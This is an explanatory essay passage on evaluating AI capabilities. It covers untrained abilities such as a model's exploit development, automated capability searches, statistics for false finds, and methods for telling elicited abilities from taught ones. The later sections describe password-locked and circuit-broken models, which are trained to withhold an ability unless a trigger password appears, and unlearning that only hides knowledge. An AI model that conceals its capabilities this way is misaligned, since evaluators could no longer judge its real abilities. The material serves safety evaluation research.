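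Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues raise the broader possibility in the title of their paper "Are emergent abilities in large language models just in-context learning?", which is cited in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). If the answer is yes, many surprising abilities would reduce to one general ability combined with knowledge from training. Larger models would score better on unfamiliar tasks because they made better use of the prompt, without needing to have acquired a separate ability for each task.

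Researchers can examine this explanation by running the same test with and without worked examples. If the score collapses without them, that suggests the model was learning the task from the prompt. The result is harder to interpret if the score holds up, because the model may have practised the task in training, or a plain request may trigger much the same process as the examples do in a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The invented tests used a plain prompt, so the model could not have learned from worked examples, but the wording of each question could still have helped it work out the task.

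Even if the explanation is right, in-context learning remains somewhat surprising. Arora and Goyal list it among the "ultimate forms of emergence" because it is not an explicit part of the training goal, which is to predict the next word. The explanation also makes little difference to what people can do with the model. Someone with a harmful purpose can supply the examples as easily as a tester can.

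### The claim about Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known recent claim of an untrained ability concerns Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the day Anthropic announced the model, describes its skill at finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. The researchers wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and said the improvements that help the model repair vulnerabilities also help it exploit them.

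The headline comparison used vulnerabilities in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had since fixed. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) added results from two new academic benchmarks. The table includes an older benchmark, CyberGym, in which the model has to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description.

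| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved as intended | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench, vulnerabilities taken to the highest level | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| CyberGym, score with one attempt | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The Firefox figure is the most dramatic and probably the least informative about breadth. In the version of the test described in the model's system card, Anthropic ran 250 trials, and almost every success relied on the same two vulnerabilities. Across that test and a second one that excluded those two, Mythos Preview used four distinct vulnerabilities and Opus 4.6 used one. ExploitGym covers far more software and still shows a tenfold difference.

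The model's developer ran most of these tests, but other evidence supports the results. The ExploitBench team verified the results on its benchmark. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a step up from earlier models, and Epoch AI judged the model's exploit development to be about seven months ahead of trend. It is harder to establish what the model's training prepared it for.

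Memory of the test questions can explain only part of the models' performance. Carlini and colleagues turned to previously unreported vulnerabilities because a model might remember the solution to a known one. Cheng and colleagues similarly tested models on 12 exploits of smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money), all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 when given eight attempts at each. One of ExploitBench's creators recognised a model's approach as one he had discussed privately with another expert, and said there was no public information about it.

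The model could have had practice in exploit development even though the vulnerabilities were new. Anthropic trained it on public web pages, public and private data sets, and material generated by other models, and the web contains many accounts of old exploits. Unless filtering removed them, the training data included worked examples of exploit development. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement if "explicitly train" refers only to what its staff set out to teach.

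Anthropic also appears to have trained an earlier model on closely related tasks. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes the security skills of the company's previous models as by-products of building generally useful assistants. It then says that Anthropic assigned researchers to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities and at testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The researchers deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

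Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different tasks, but both require reading code closely and understanding how it can fail. If Anthropic used similar training for Mythos Preview, it could truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained the model to develop exploits, even though the model had practised a related skill at length. Anthropic has not said whether it used such training. A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, reported that the company "didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks". This is a broader claim than Anthropic made, since Anthropic's statement does not rule out training on defensive security work.

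The claim therefore most likely belongs at "close relatives of the task" on the ladder. Anthropic had recently built training for defensive security, regarded it as urgent, and had little reason to drop it from a stronger model. If it did leave that training out, the claim would move down to component skills, such as programming, reasoning and persisting through long tasks. An exploit needs many steps to succeed in a row, so general gains in those skills could produce many more finished exploits without any security training. If the training tasks included exploit exercises, the claim would be wrong on any ordinary reading.

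### What outsiders cannot check

The system card for Mythos Preview describes the training data in general terms and does not list the training tasks. Anthropic attributes the model's unusually large overall gains to specific advances by human researchers, but withholds the details because it considers the research sensitive. It says it gave outside reviewers more information, but the public cannot tell whether those advances involved anything related to security.

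Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that most models had no public figures on how far their training data overlaps with tests. Their paper, *Position*, calls on developers to report this overlap, which outsiders cannot measure directly because they do not have the training data.

Researchers who have the training tasks can check them for overlap with the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million possible pairs. It looked first for identical stretches of text, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks with the same meaning in different words. The comparison used the full instructions for each training task but left out the tests' reference answers and private scoring rules.

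This kind of check can find copied or reworded questions. It is less suited to showing whether a model was trained on the same type of task with different material, which is the main uncertainty about Mythos Preview. It also covers only the tasks on the list and cannot show what the earlier pretraining data contained.

A version of the equal-practice experiment could help explain the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview without publishing the training data. An independent laboratory would fine-tune both models on the same security exercises and test them again. If Opus 4.6 caught up, unequal practice would be a plausible explanation for the gap. If Mythos Preview stayed far ahead, Anthropic's claim that the gap came from general improvement would look stronger. In practice, only Anthropic or a government body working with it could reasonably run the experiment, because it would require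 access to both models' weights and would make Opus 4.6 more dangerous.

A simpler arrangement would be for Anthropic to show the list of training tasks to a body such as the AI Security Institute, which could report whether the list included exploit development, defensive security work or neither. Reviewers might still disagree about which tasks are closely related to the capability, but they would know which tasks the model was trained on.

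## How to search for capabilities that were never targeted

Before releasing a strong model, AI companies mostly test it for dangers they have named in advance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its members' practices, mentions help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. For each danger, testers check whether the model could contribute to it. To find untargeted capabilities, they have to look for abilities that training did not aim at, which is a much larger area. They cannot cover all of it, and if they run hundreds of tests, they will probably credit the model with some abilities it does not have.

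### The search, step by step

1. List the capabilities the developer targeted, noting how closely the training tasks resembled each one.
2. Build tests of capabilities outside that list.
3. Write fresh items for those tests instead of borrowing published questions.
4. Run the same items on the new model, its predecessor and, where possible, checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
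5. Repeat the failed tests with better elicitation.
6. Confirm each success on a second, newly written set of items.

New test items guard against contamination, but rewording old questions is a poor way to create them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically. A score from a single wording of each item may therefore depend on that wording. Testers can write several versions of each item, or generate items by rule from random numbers and words so that exact copies are unlikely to be in the training data.

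Testing the predecessor on the same fresh items shows whether an ability is new. If the old model does just as well, people had overlooked the ability for at least one generation of models. If only the new model succeeds, checkpoints can help locate the cause, because a jump in score between two checkpoints points to the training between them. Outsiders rarely have checkpoints, although the developers of a few open models, such as Olmo 3, publish them. All the models need the same prompts and number of attempts, since a better prompt for the new model could be mistaken for progress.

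A model may fail a test only because the prompt was bad, which is why the fifth step repeats the test with different prompts. But each repeat also gives a model that is guessing another chance to pass by luck, so testers should record every prompt they try.

### Tests for abilities nobody has thought of

The main difficulty is in the second step. Testers can write tests only for abilities they have thought of, and the most surprising abilities are likely to be ones nobody has thought of. A single team's tests will also reflect its own interests.

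One response is to ask more people to write tests, as BIG-bench did in an early attempt in 2022. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), its organisers argued that existing tests were narrow and often targeted abilities researchers already knew models had, so they could not reveal new ones. They let anyone submit a task and collected more than 200. The tasks were more varied than one team would have produced, but they all came from people interested enough in language models to write a test for one. The tasks have also been public for years, so a high score today may reflect training on them.

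Another response is to have a model write the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be the same model. The program keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". Each round then works as follows:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as computer code with instructions and a scoring rule.
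2. It checks its draft for errors, sees how easily the subject solves the tasks, and adjusts the difficulty.
3. A filter finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist drops the proposal if it is not "interestingly new" by comparison.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The program records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a failure if it fails consistently.

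With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed when asked to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat". About a fifth of the proposals were still passing the novelty filter at the end, so the search was not exhausted.

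The search results depend partly on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over that role, it produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for an underwater species that communicates by echoes. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientist models. These would still have learned from much the same human text, so they would probably miss abilities that people have rarely written about.

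Human participants judged 92.2 per cent of the GPT-4o tasks to be clear and valid. The automatic judge's marks agreed fairly well with theirs, and its F1 score was 0.86. F1 combines the share of recorded successes that were real and the share of real successes that were recorded, and equals 1 when both are perfect. Agreement was worse on very difficult tasks, and the automatic judge passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones. Both weaknesses matter here because surprising abilities are likely to involve difficult tasks, and a lenient judge records some failures as new abilities.

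A strict marker would probably have failed one of the answers that the paper presents as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. GPT-4o had to describe an object from its front, side and top views. The side view showed a rectangle with a triangle on top, but GPT-4o described a square pyramid, which would look like a plain triangle from the side. It also gave the height as 3 units from base to apex and 5 units in total, without mentioning a block underneath that would explain the difference.

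Later systems use similar methods for other purposes. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model divide a field into capabilities and choose the most informative ones to test next. Its trial in mathematics covered 78 capabilities with more than 8,500 tasks. This is more systematic than letting a model invent tasks freely, but someone still has to choose the field.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) extends the task generator of Lu and colleagues so that the tasks and the models change together. The program makes new models by merging the weights of existing ones, and makes tasks harder or easier depending on how many models pass. It is meant to produce a group of small models that together can solve many kinds of problem, while an auditor wants to learn about one model. The program also removes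 tasks that no model can solve, since some may be impossible. An auditor should keep those that have a valid answer, because a later model's new ability might first appear on a task that every earlier model failed.

### Open-ended use and the unmasked author

Many discoveries come from ordinary use rather than testing. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) observes that developers typically see the full range of a model's failures only after release, once many different people have used it. The paper presents SURF, a search tool for finding such failures earlier, but SURF needs a description of the kind of failure to look for.

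Open-ended use first drew attention to models' ability to recognise an author from a piece of writing. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler reportedly tried the base version of GPT-4 as a writing assistant by having it simulate a conversation about a draft. The simulated assistant kept naming Drexler as the author. In another reported case, a programmer gave a base model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after a couple of rounds it produced a link containing the programmer's name.

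A typical test of a chat model would have missed this ability to identify a prompt's author. Such tests use tasks chosen in advance, and few testers had thought to ask who wrote the prompt. Developers also fine-tune chat models to avoid speculation, so a chat model might decline to name an author even if it could make a good guess. A base model has not been fine-tuned this way, and information about who is writing helps it predict what comes next.

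These stories were leads that still needed proper measurement. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave chat-style models a single text and told them to name its author even if they were unsure. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,136 anonymous reviews submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews came from 3,342 people, so picking one of them at random would have been right about 0.03 per cent of the time.

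The models could not have memorised the answers, because neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. For other kinds of writing, the researchers used texts posted after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. This was a stricter limit than the model's stated knowledge cutoff, which may not cover post-training. Opus 5.5 still named a co-author of 43 per cent of new papers on language processing. The researchers sent most of their queries through a plain programming interface, because in an early run the model had quoted the account owner's email address, which it got from their coding tool.

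Opus 5.5's ability to recognise who wrote a text it has never seen relies on memory of that person's other writing. The model identified none of the 91 stories by authors it had rated as unknown to it. But the ability takes more than recalling a stored answer, and one plain prompt was enough to elicit it once somebody had thought of the question.

### Chess from a text model

In September 2023, users discovered that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI text-completion model, could play chess at roughly the level of a skilled human player. The user supplies the moves so far in standard notation, and the model continues the text with the next move. Carlini describes losing to it in *Playing chess with large language models* (2023). GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, could not finish a game against Carlini without making illegal moves.

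The format seems to explain much of the difference. Willison (2024) describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as the older completion model. Including three worked examples in the prompt was one of the most effective changes. A tester who had only asked a chat model for its next move might have concluded that it could not play.

Web text contains many copies of common openings, so good opening moves are weak evidence that a model can play chess. Carlini therefore played a few dozen games into positions that had never occurred online. The model still played well, and it made at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports a more direct check on a small model trained only on chess games. The researchers had the model's training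 data, and in a random sample of 100 games, every one had departed from that data by the tenth turn.

A new position can still closely resemble old ones. Carlini also gave the model puzzles in which a legal but absurd series of moves led to the same board, and it did only half as well. The absurd moves may have led it to predict what beginners would play, or it may have failed to keep track of where the pieces were.

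In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) deliberately varied how familiar the chess positions were. They built 1,500 positions in three equal groups and asked each model for the best move. The table gives the share of illegal moves for two of the models.

| Type of position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
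|---|---|---|
| Common in games between strong players | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in every position, so the increase suggests that the models relied heavily on familiar patterns. The figures probably understate what the models could do, because the researchers used the lowest reasoning settings and counted badly written moves as illegal. Badly written moves made up 14.4 per cent of Claude's answers. GPT-5 improved greatly with more reasoning, though it still did worst on the random boards. Carlini's games rule out copying whole games from memory, but they do not show that the model could play equally well on any legal board.

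It is also doubtful that chess was an untargeted capability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, and only those between players rated 1800 or higher, which is strong club level. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may have been trained on different data. But if OpenAI selected games by player strength, someone there had probably thought about how well its models would play.

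### Detecting an injected thought

Introspection is a better candidate for an untargeted capability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) investigated whether Anthropic's models could report on their own internal activity. Training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can write a convincing description without any access to its own state. The experiment therefore needed a fact that the model could learn only from that state.

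Lindsey created such a fact by changing the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each of 50 randomly selected words, Lindsey recorded the activations when the model read a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents the word. Lindsey added this pattern to the activations while the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought.

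At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. A successful answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the word, since otherwise the model could have noticed the word in its own answer.

Lindsey picked the words at random and the prompt did not contain them, so memorised text could not have supplied the answers. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect anything, which counts against a general tendency to make such claims. Lindsey also injected the patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The number of "yes" answers did not rise, which suggests that the injections did not make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question.

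The 20 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of many settings tried. With zero false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Neither problem could easily explain the result, especially as the model also had to name the right concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on open models and shows why the control trials are necessary. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 reported an injected thought in about 40 per cent of the trials where there was one, which looks like twice Opus 4.1's success rate. But it also reported an injected thought in 42 per cent of the control trials, where there was none.

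The researchers then tested the published checkpoints of an Olmo model. Neither the base model nor the version after supervised fine-tuning could tell the two kinds of trial apart. The ability first appeared after the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers reran that stage with different data, removing any one subject area did not eliminate the ability, and training on any single area produced it to some extent. The ability therefore does not seem to come from a particular set of exercises included to teach it.

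### False finds across many tests

Suppose a tester runs 40 yes/no tests of 20 items each, counts any score above 0.7 as evidence of an ability, and the model guesses every answer. To pass a test, the model needs at least 15 correct answers. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, 21,700 contain at least 15 right ones, so the probability of passing is about 0.021. If the tests are independent, the chance that the tester finds at least one ability the model doesn't have is 1 − (1 − 0.021)⁴⁰, or about 57 per cent.

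Larger searches produce more false finds. The GPT-4o search had 1,330 tasks. They were not in this yes/no form, but 1,330 tests that were would produce about 28 false finds at the same rate. Retrying failed tests also produces more false finds. If the tester tried five prompts on each of the 40 tests and the model guessed afresh each time, the chance of at least one false find would be about 98 per cent.

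The simplest way to limit false finds across many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which *You've Changed* (2025) uses to detect changes in language models. The tester chooses an acceptable risk of a false find for the whole search, such as 0.05, and divides it by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a result counts only if the chance of scoring at least as well by guessing is at most 0.00125. On a test with 20 yes/no items, 17 correct answers just miss this threshold, so the model needs 18.

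A stricter standard also misses more real abilities. The table compares it with the plain cutoff and with a rule that the model must pass the cutoff on two separate sets of 20 items. The last column is for a model that can really answer 75 per cent of such questions.

| Rule for counting a find | Chance of any false find in 40 tests | Chance of detecting the real ability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15 of 20 correct | 57% | 62% |
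| At least 18 of 20 correct (Bonferroni) | 0.8% | 9% |
| At least 15 of 20 correct, twice | 1.7% | 38% |

Confirming passes on fresh items removes nearly all the false finds and keeps four times as many of the real ones as the Bonferroni rule does. It takes little extra work, because the tester writes a second set only for the tests that the model passed. Longer tests also help. With 100 yes/no items, the corrected standard is 66 correct answers, and a model with a true score of 0.75 would reach it about 98 per cent of the time.

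Another method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false finds among all the finds. As *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) explains, the tester calculates, for each test, the probability of scoring at least that high by guessing, then ranks these probabilities from smallest to largest. With k tests and a limit of 5 per cent, the threshold for the probability in position j is 0.05 × j/k. In a search with 40 tests, the first threshold is 0.00125 and the tenth is 0.0125. The tester finds the last probability in the list that is no higher than its threshold, then accepts that result and all those before it. The procedure suits an early search, where a few false leads do little harm, but a public claim that a model has a dangerous ability calls for a stricter standard.

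Comparing models multiplies the number of tests again. A new model, its predecessor and four checkpoints make 15 pairs, so 40 tests involve 600 comparisons. The results are not independent, because every model answers the same items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes corrections that account for this by resampling the data.

Suppose Tests A, B and C came from a batch of 40. The probability of getting at least 37 of Test A's 50 items right by guessing is about 0.0005, which meets the Bonferroni standard. The probability of guessing at least 110 of Test B's 200 items right is less than one in a billion. Luck is a poor explanation for either result, but the evidence against it is much stronger for Test B, which the 0.7 cutoff rejects. A model could hardly guess the answers to Test C, because its questions are open-ended.

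All three results still need to be checked on a second set of items, partly because a search selects for high scores. For example, a model with a true score of 0.60 can pass a cutoff of 0.75 on a 20-item test only by scoring well above its true score. It will average 0.60 on the next set, so the second score is the one to report.

Someone else should write the second set of questions, since the same writer may repeat the same mistake. For example, if "yes" is the right answer to 15 of the 20 questions in each set, a model that always answers "yes" will score 0.75 on both.

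## How to tell a hidden ability from a missing one

A model that lacks an ability can get the same low score as one that has it but doesn't show it. The 0.12 on Test C, for instance, could come from a model that can solve only those 24 questions, or from one that would solve half of the 200 with a better prompt. This matters for safety because anyone with access to a model might bring out a hidden ability with little effort, whereas adding a missing one takes substantial training. The main way to tell the two apart is to measure how much information someone has to add before the model performs well.

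### Eliciting and teaching

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable as long as it doesn't supply the ability. For translating single words from French to English, telling the model to imitate a professional translator would be reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt would not. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since a prompt nobody has tried might work.

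Fine-tuning raises the same problem, because a large enough training set can supply what the dictionary did. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes elicitation as raising the likelihood of behaviour the model could already reach, and creation (or teaching) as widening the range of behaviour it can reach. The type of training alone doesn't show which has happened. Supervised fine-tuning on very good examples can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning may only amplify what the base model already did, especially if the developer keeps the trained model close to the base model.

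"Could already reach" still needs a measure, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with the model's help:

C(T, δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) for which P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights and P is a program. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so its length includes whatever information someone had to add. A program that solved school mathematics problems without any language model would presumably be very long. But programs of 151 kilobytes, the size of a single image, reached strong scores on some of the tasks when they could use the weights of SmolLM3 or Olmo 3.

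The researchers also compared models at different stages of training. Strong scores first became possible after pretraining, but getting a pretrained model's best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. On this measure, post-training mostly made existing abilities easier to elicit, at least for the mathematics, translation and instruction-following tasks tested.

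Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so every measured length is an upper limit. The paper also gives no length below which adaptation counts as eliciting, because there seems to be no principled way to choose one. Eliciting and teaching are therefore better understood as two ends of a scale.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

To find out whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model that certainly has an ability it doesn't show. They know of only a few natural cases, so Greenblatt and colleagues made artificial ones, called password-locked models:

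1. They fine-tuned a strong model to do a task well, and a much weaker model to attempt the same task.
2. They trained the strong base model to imitate the strong answers when the prompt contained a password and the weak answers when it did not.
3. They then tried to recover the strong answers without using the password.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the prompts without it contained a decoy, such as a remark about catching a swordfish, so the model had to respond to the password itself and not to any odd sentence. The main tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

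| What the tester has | How much of the hidden ability came back |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of long written answers | Most of it, often after a single demonstration |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred |
| Demonstrations by a weaker model | Some of it, often far from all |
| Only a check of whether each answer is right | Most of it, if the locked model sometimes succeeded |

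One demonstration could hardly teach a model to program, so the quick recovery suggests that the demonstration elicited an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions probably need more examples because each answer is a single letter, which carries at most two bits of information when there are four options, far less than a written solution.

Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. This is further evidence that the demonstrations brought out existing abilities rather than teaching new ones, since examples from one field contain few of the facts needed in another. But recovery varied across MMLU subjects.

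In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden abilities harder to recover. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some with circuit-breaking, which is training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could bring out the actual ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activations, failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the circuit-broken models.

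Hofstätter and colleagues found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access. Prompting may therefore be an adequate check for a multiple-choice test but a poor one for long answers. Test C has open-ended questions, so its tester should be cautious about drawing conclusions from a few failed prompts.

### Facts that nobody could guess

Password-locking experiments show that an ability known to be hidden comes back quickly with training. A tester with an ordinary model has to infer from quick learning that the ability was already there, without knowing how quick is quick enough. If the model shows some knowledge after 50 training steps, the tester can't tell from the step count alone whether that knowledge was hidden or new.

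Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by training on some facts and testing on others. They studied unlearning, which developers use to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. One of their question sets asks for the years of major twentieth-century events. Learning the year of one event helps little with another, so if training on some events restores the answers about others, those answers must still have been in the weights.

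For each set of questions, researchers retrained the model that had undergone unlearning on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, its accuracy was at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This held for every unlearning method tested, so the methods had hidden most of the information without removing it.

That ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it includes points a model would get by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 0.65 on questions with four options. A recovery of 88 per cent means a score of 0.57. A model that knew nothing would score 0.25, which the ratio would count as a recovery of 38 per cent. Subtracting the chance level from both scores lowers the recovery from 88 to about 80 per cent, which is still most of the knowledge.

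Training a model on half of a test's questions and scoring it on the other half works well for detecting hidden knowledge of facts, but less well for skills. Someone who practises half the problems in an algebra book will get better at the other half, and so may a model that never knew algebra. The tester therefore needs to give the same training to a control, such as a model known to lack the skill, and see how much it improves.

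### How few parameters are enough

Another approach limits how much training can change the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) freezes nearly all of a model's parameters and trains a few randomly chosen ones. It then measures how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this training closes. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50 per cent of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent. If the pretrained model scored 0.30 and the fully fine-tuned one 0.70, the partly trained models would score up to 0.50 and about 0.68.

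A hundred trained parameters are far too few to hold a skill such as multi-step reasoning, so most of what the task requires must already be in the frozen weights. The parameter counts are upper limits, since fewer might be enough if they were chosen better. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the share of the gap recovered as the number of trained parameters increases.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) showed that reinforcement learning could raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, by training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Each parameter controls a fixed pattern of changes spread over many weights, so a few numbers can shift the whole network. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached only 83 per cent.

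The number of parameters that have to be trained depends on the training method as well as on what the model could already do. Morris and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning needs more of them because the model has to reproduce every detail of a worked solution, including wording that doesn't affect the answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on whether the answer was right.

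The gain of 15 points probably overstates what the 13 parameters achieved. Morris and colleagues also quote earlier work in which the untrained model scored 88.2 per cent on the same test, which would leave a gain of under four points. A different prompt or setting may account for the rest. The model's average score on six mathematics tests is better evidence. Training 13 parameters raised it from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2, so the 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

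A small amount of training brings out an ability only if the model already has some of what it needs. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter version became substantially better at reasoning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of such solutions. They may have learned the style of the reasoning without being able to carry it out.

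### Excess description length

Neither parameters nor examples are an ideal unit. A parameter can hold a lot of information or almost none, and an example that the model could already predict adds little. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information itself, in bits. Their formula is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

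where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples and L is the average loss of the finished model on new test examples. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit when the model gave the right answer a probability of 1/2, and 4 bits when it gave it 1/16.

The sum in brackets is the total length of a compressed message containing the answers to a list of questions. Suppose two people have the questions and identical copies of a model, but only one of them has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code that uses few bits for answers the model gives a high probability. After each answer, both people train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the next answers take fewer bits. Subtracting n × L removes the part that even the finished model can't predict, and the remainder is what the model learned and can use on new questions.

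In an invented calculation with five examples, two models both start with a loss of 4 bits and end with a test loss of 0.5, so we could not tell them apart by testing before and after training.

| Example | Loss if the ability is elicited | Loss if the ability is taught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| Minus 5 × 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
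| **EDL** | **4 bits** | **13 bits** |

The first model needed one example to work out which of its abilities to use. The second had to build the ability up, and took in more than three times as much information for the same improvement. (Real teaching would take many more than five examples.)

Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In the invented case, suppose training had stopped after one example, and each model's test loss equaled its loss on the next example in the table. The first model's EDL would be 4 − 1 = 3 bits, and the second's would be 4 − 4 = 0.

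| Training examples | EDL per example, elicited | EDL per example, taught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

A steady fall in EDL per example is the characteristic sign that training is eliciting an ability the model already has, since later examples add little. When training teaches a missing ability, EDL per example may rise for a while, because early examples are of little use until the model has seen enough others.

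Learning the answer format can hide this rise. Suppose every answer must begin with "The answer is", which adds 6 bits to the loss on the first example and nothing afterwards. For the taught ability, EDL per example would then be 6, 3.5, 3.3, 3.5, 3.8. A tester who stopped after three examples would see a steady fall and wrongly conclude that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself, or converting all outputs to a standard form first.

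Training counts as eliciting a hidden ability only when a low EDL comes with a large improvement. EDL is also close to zero when the training answers are random, however long the training lasts, because the model can learn nothing that helps on new questions. EDL depends on the training settings, so a comparison between two models has to use the same ones. The analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, not the kind of training that worked best for Morris and colleagues.

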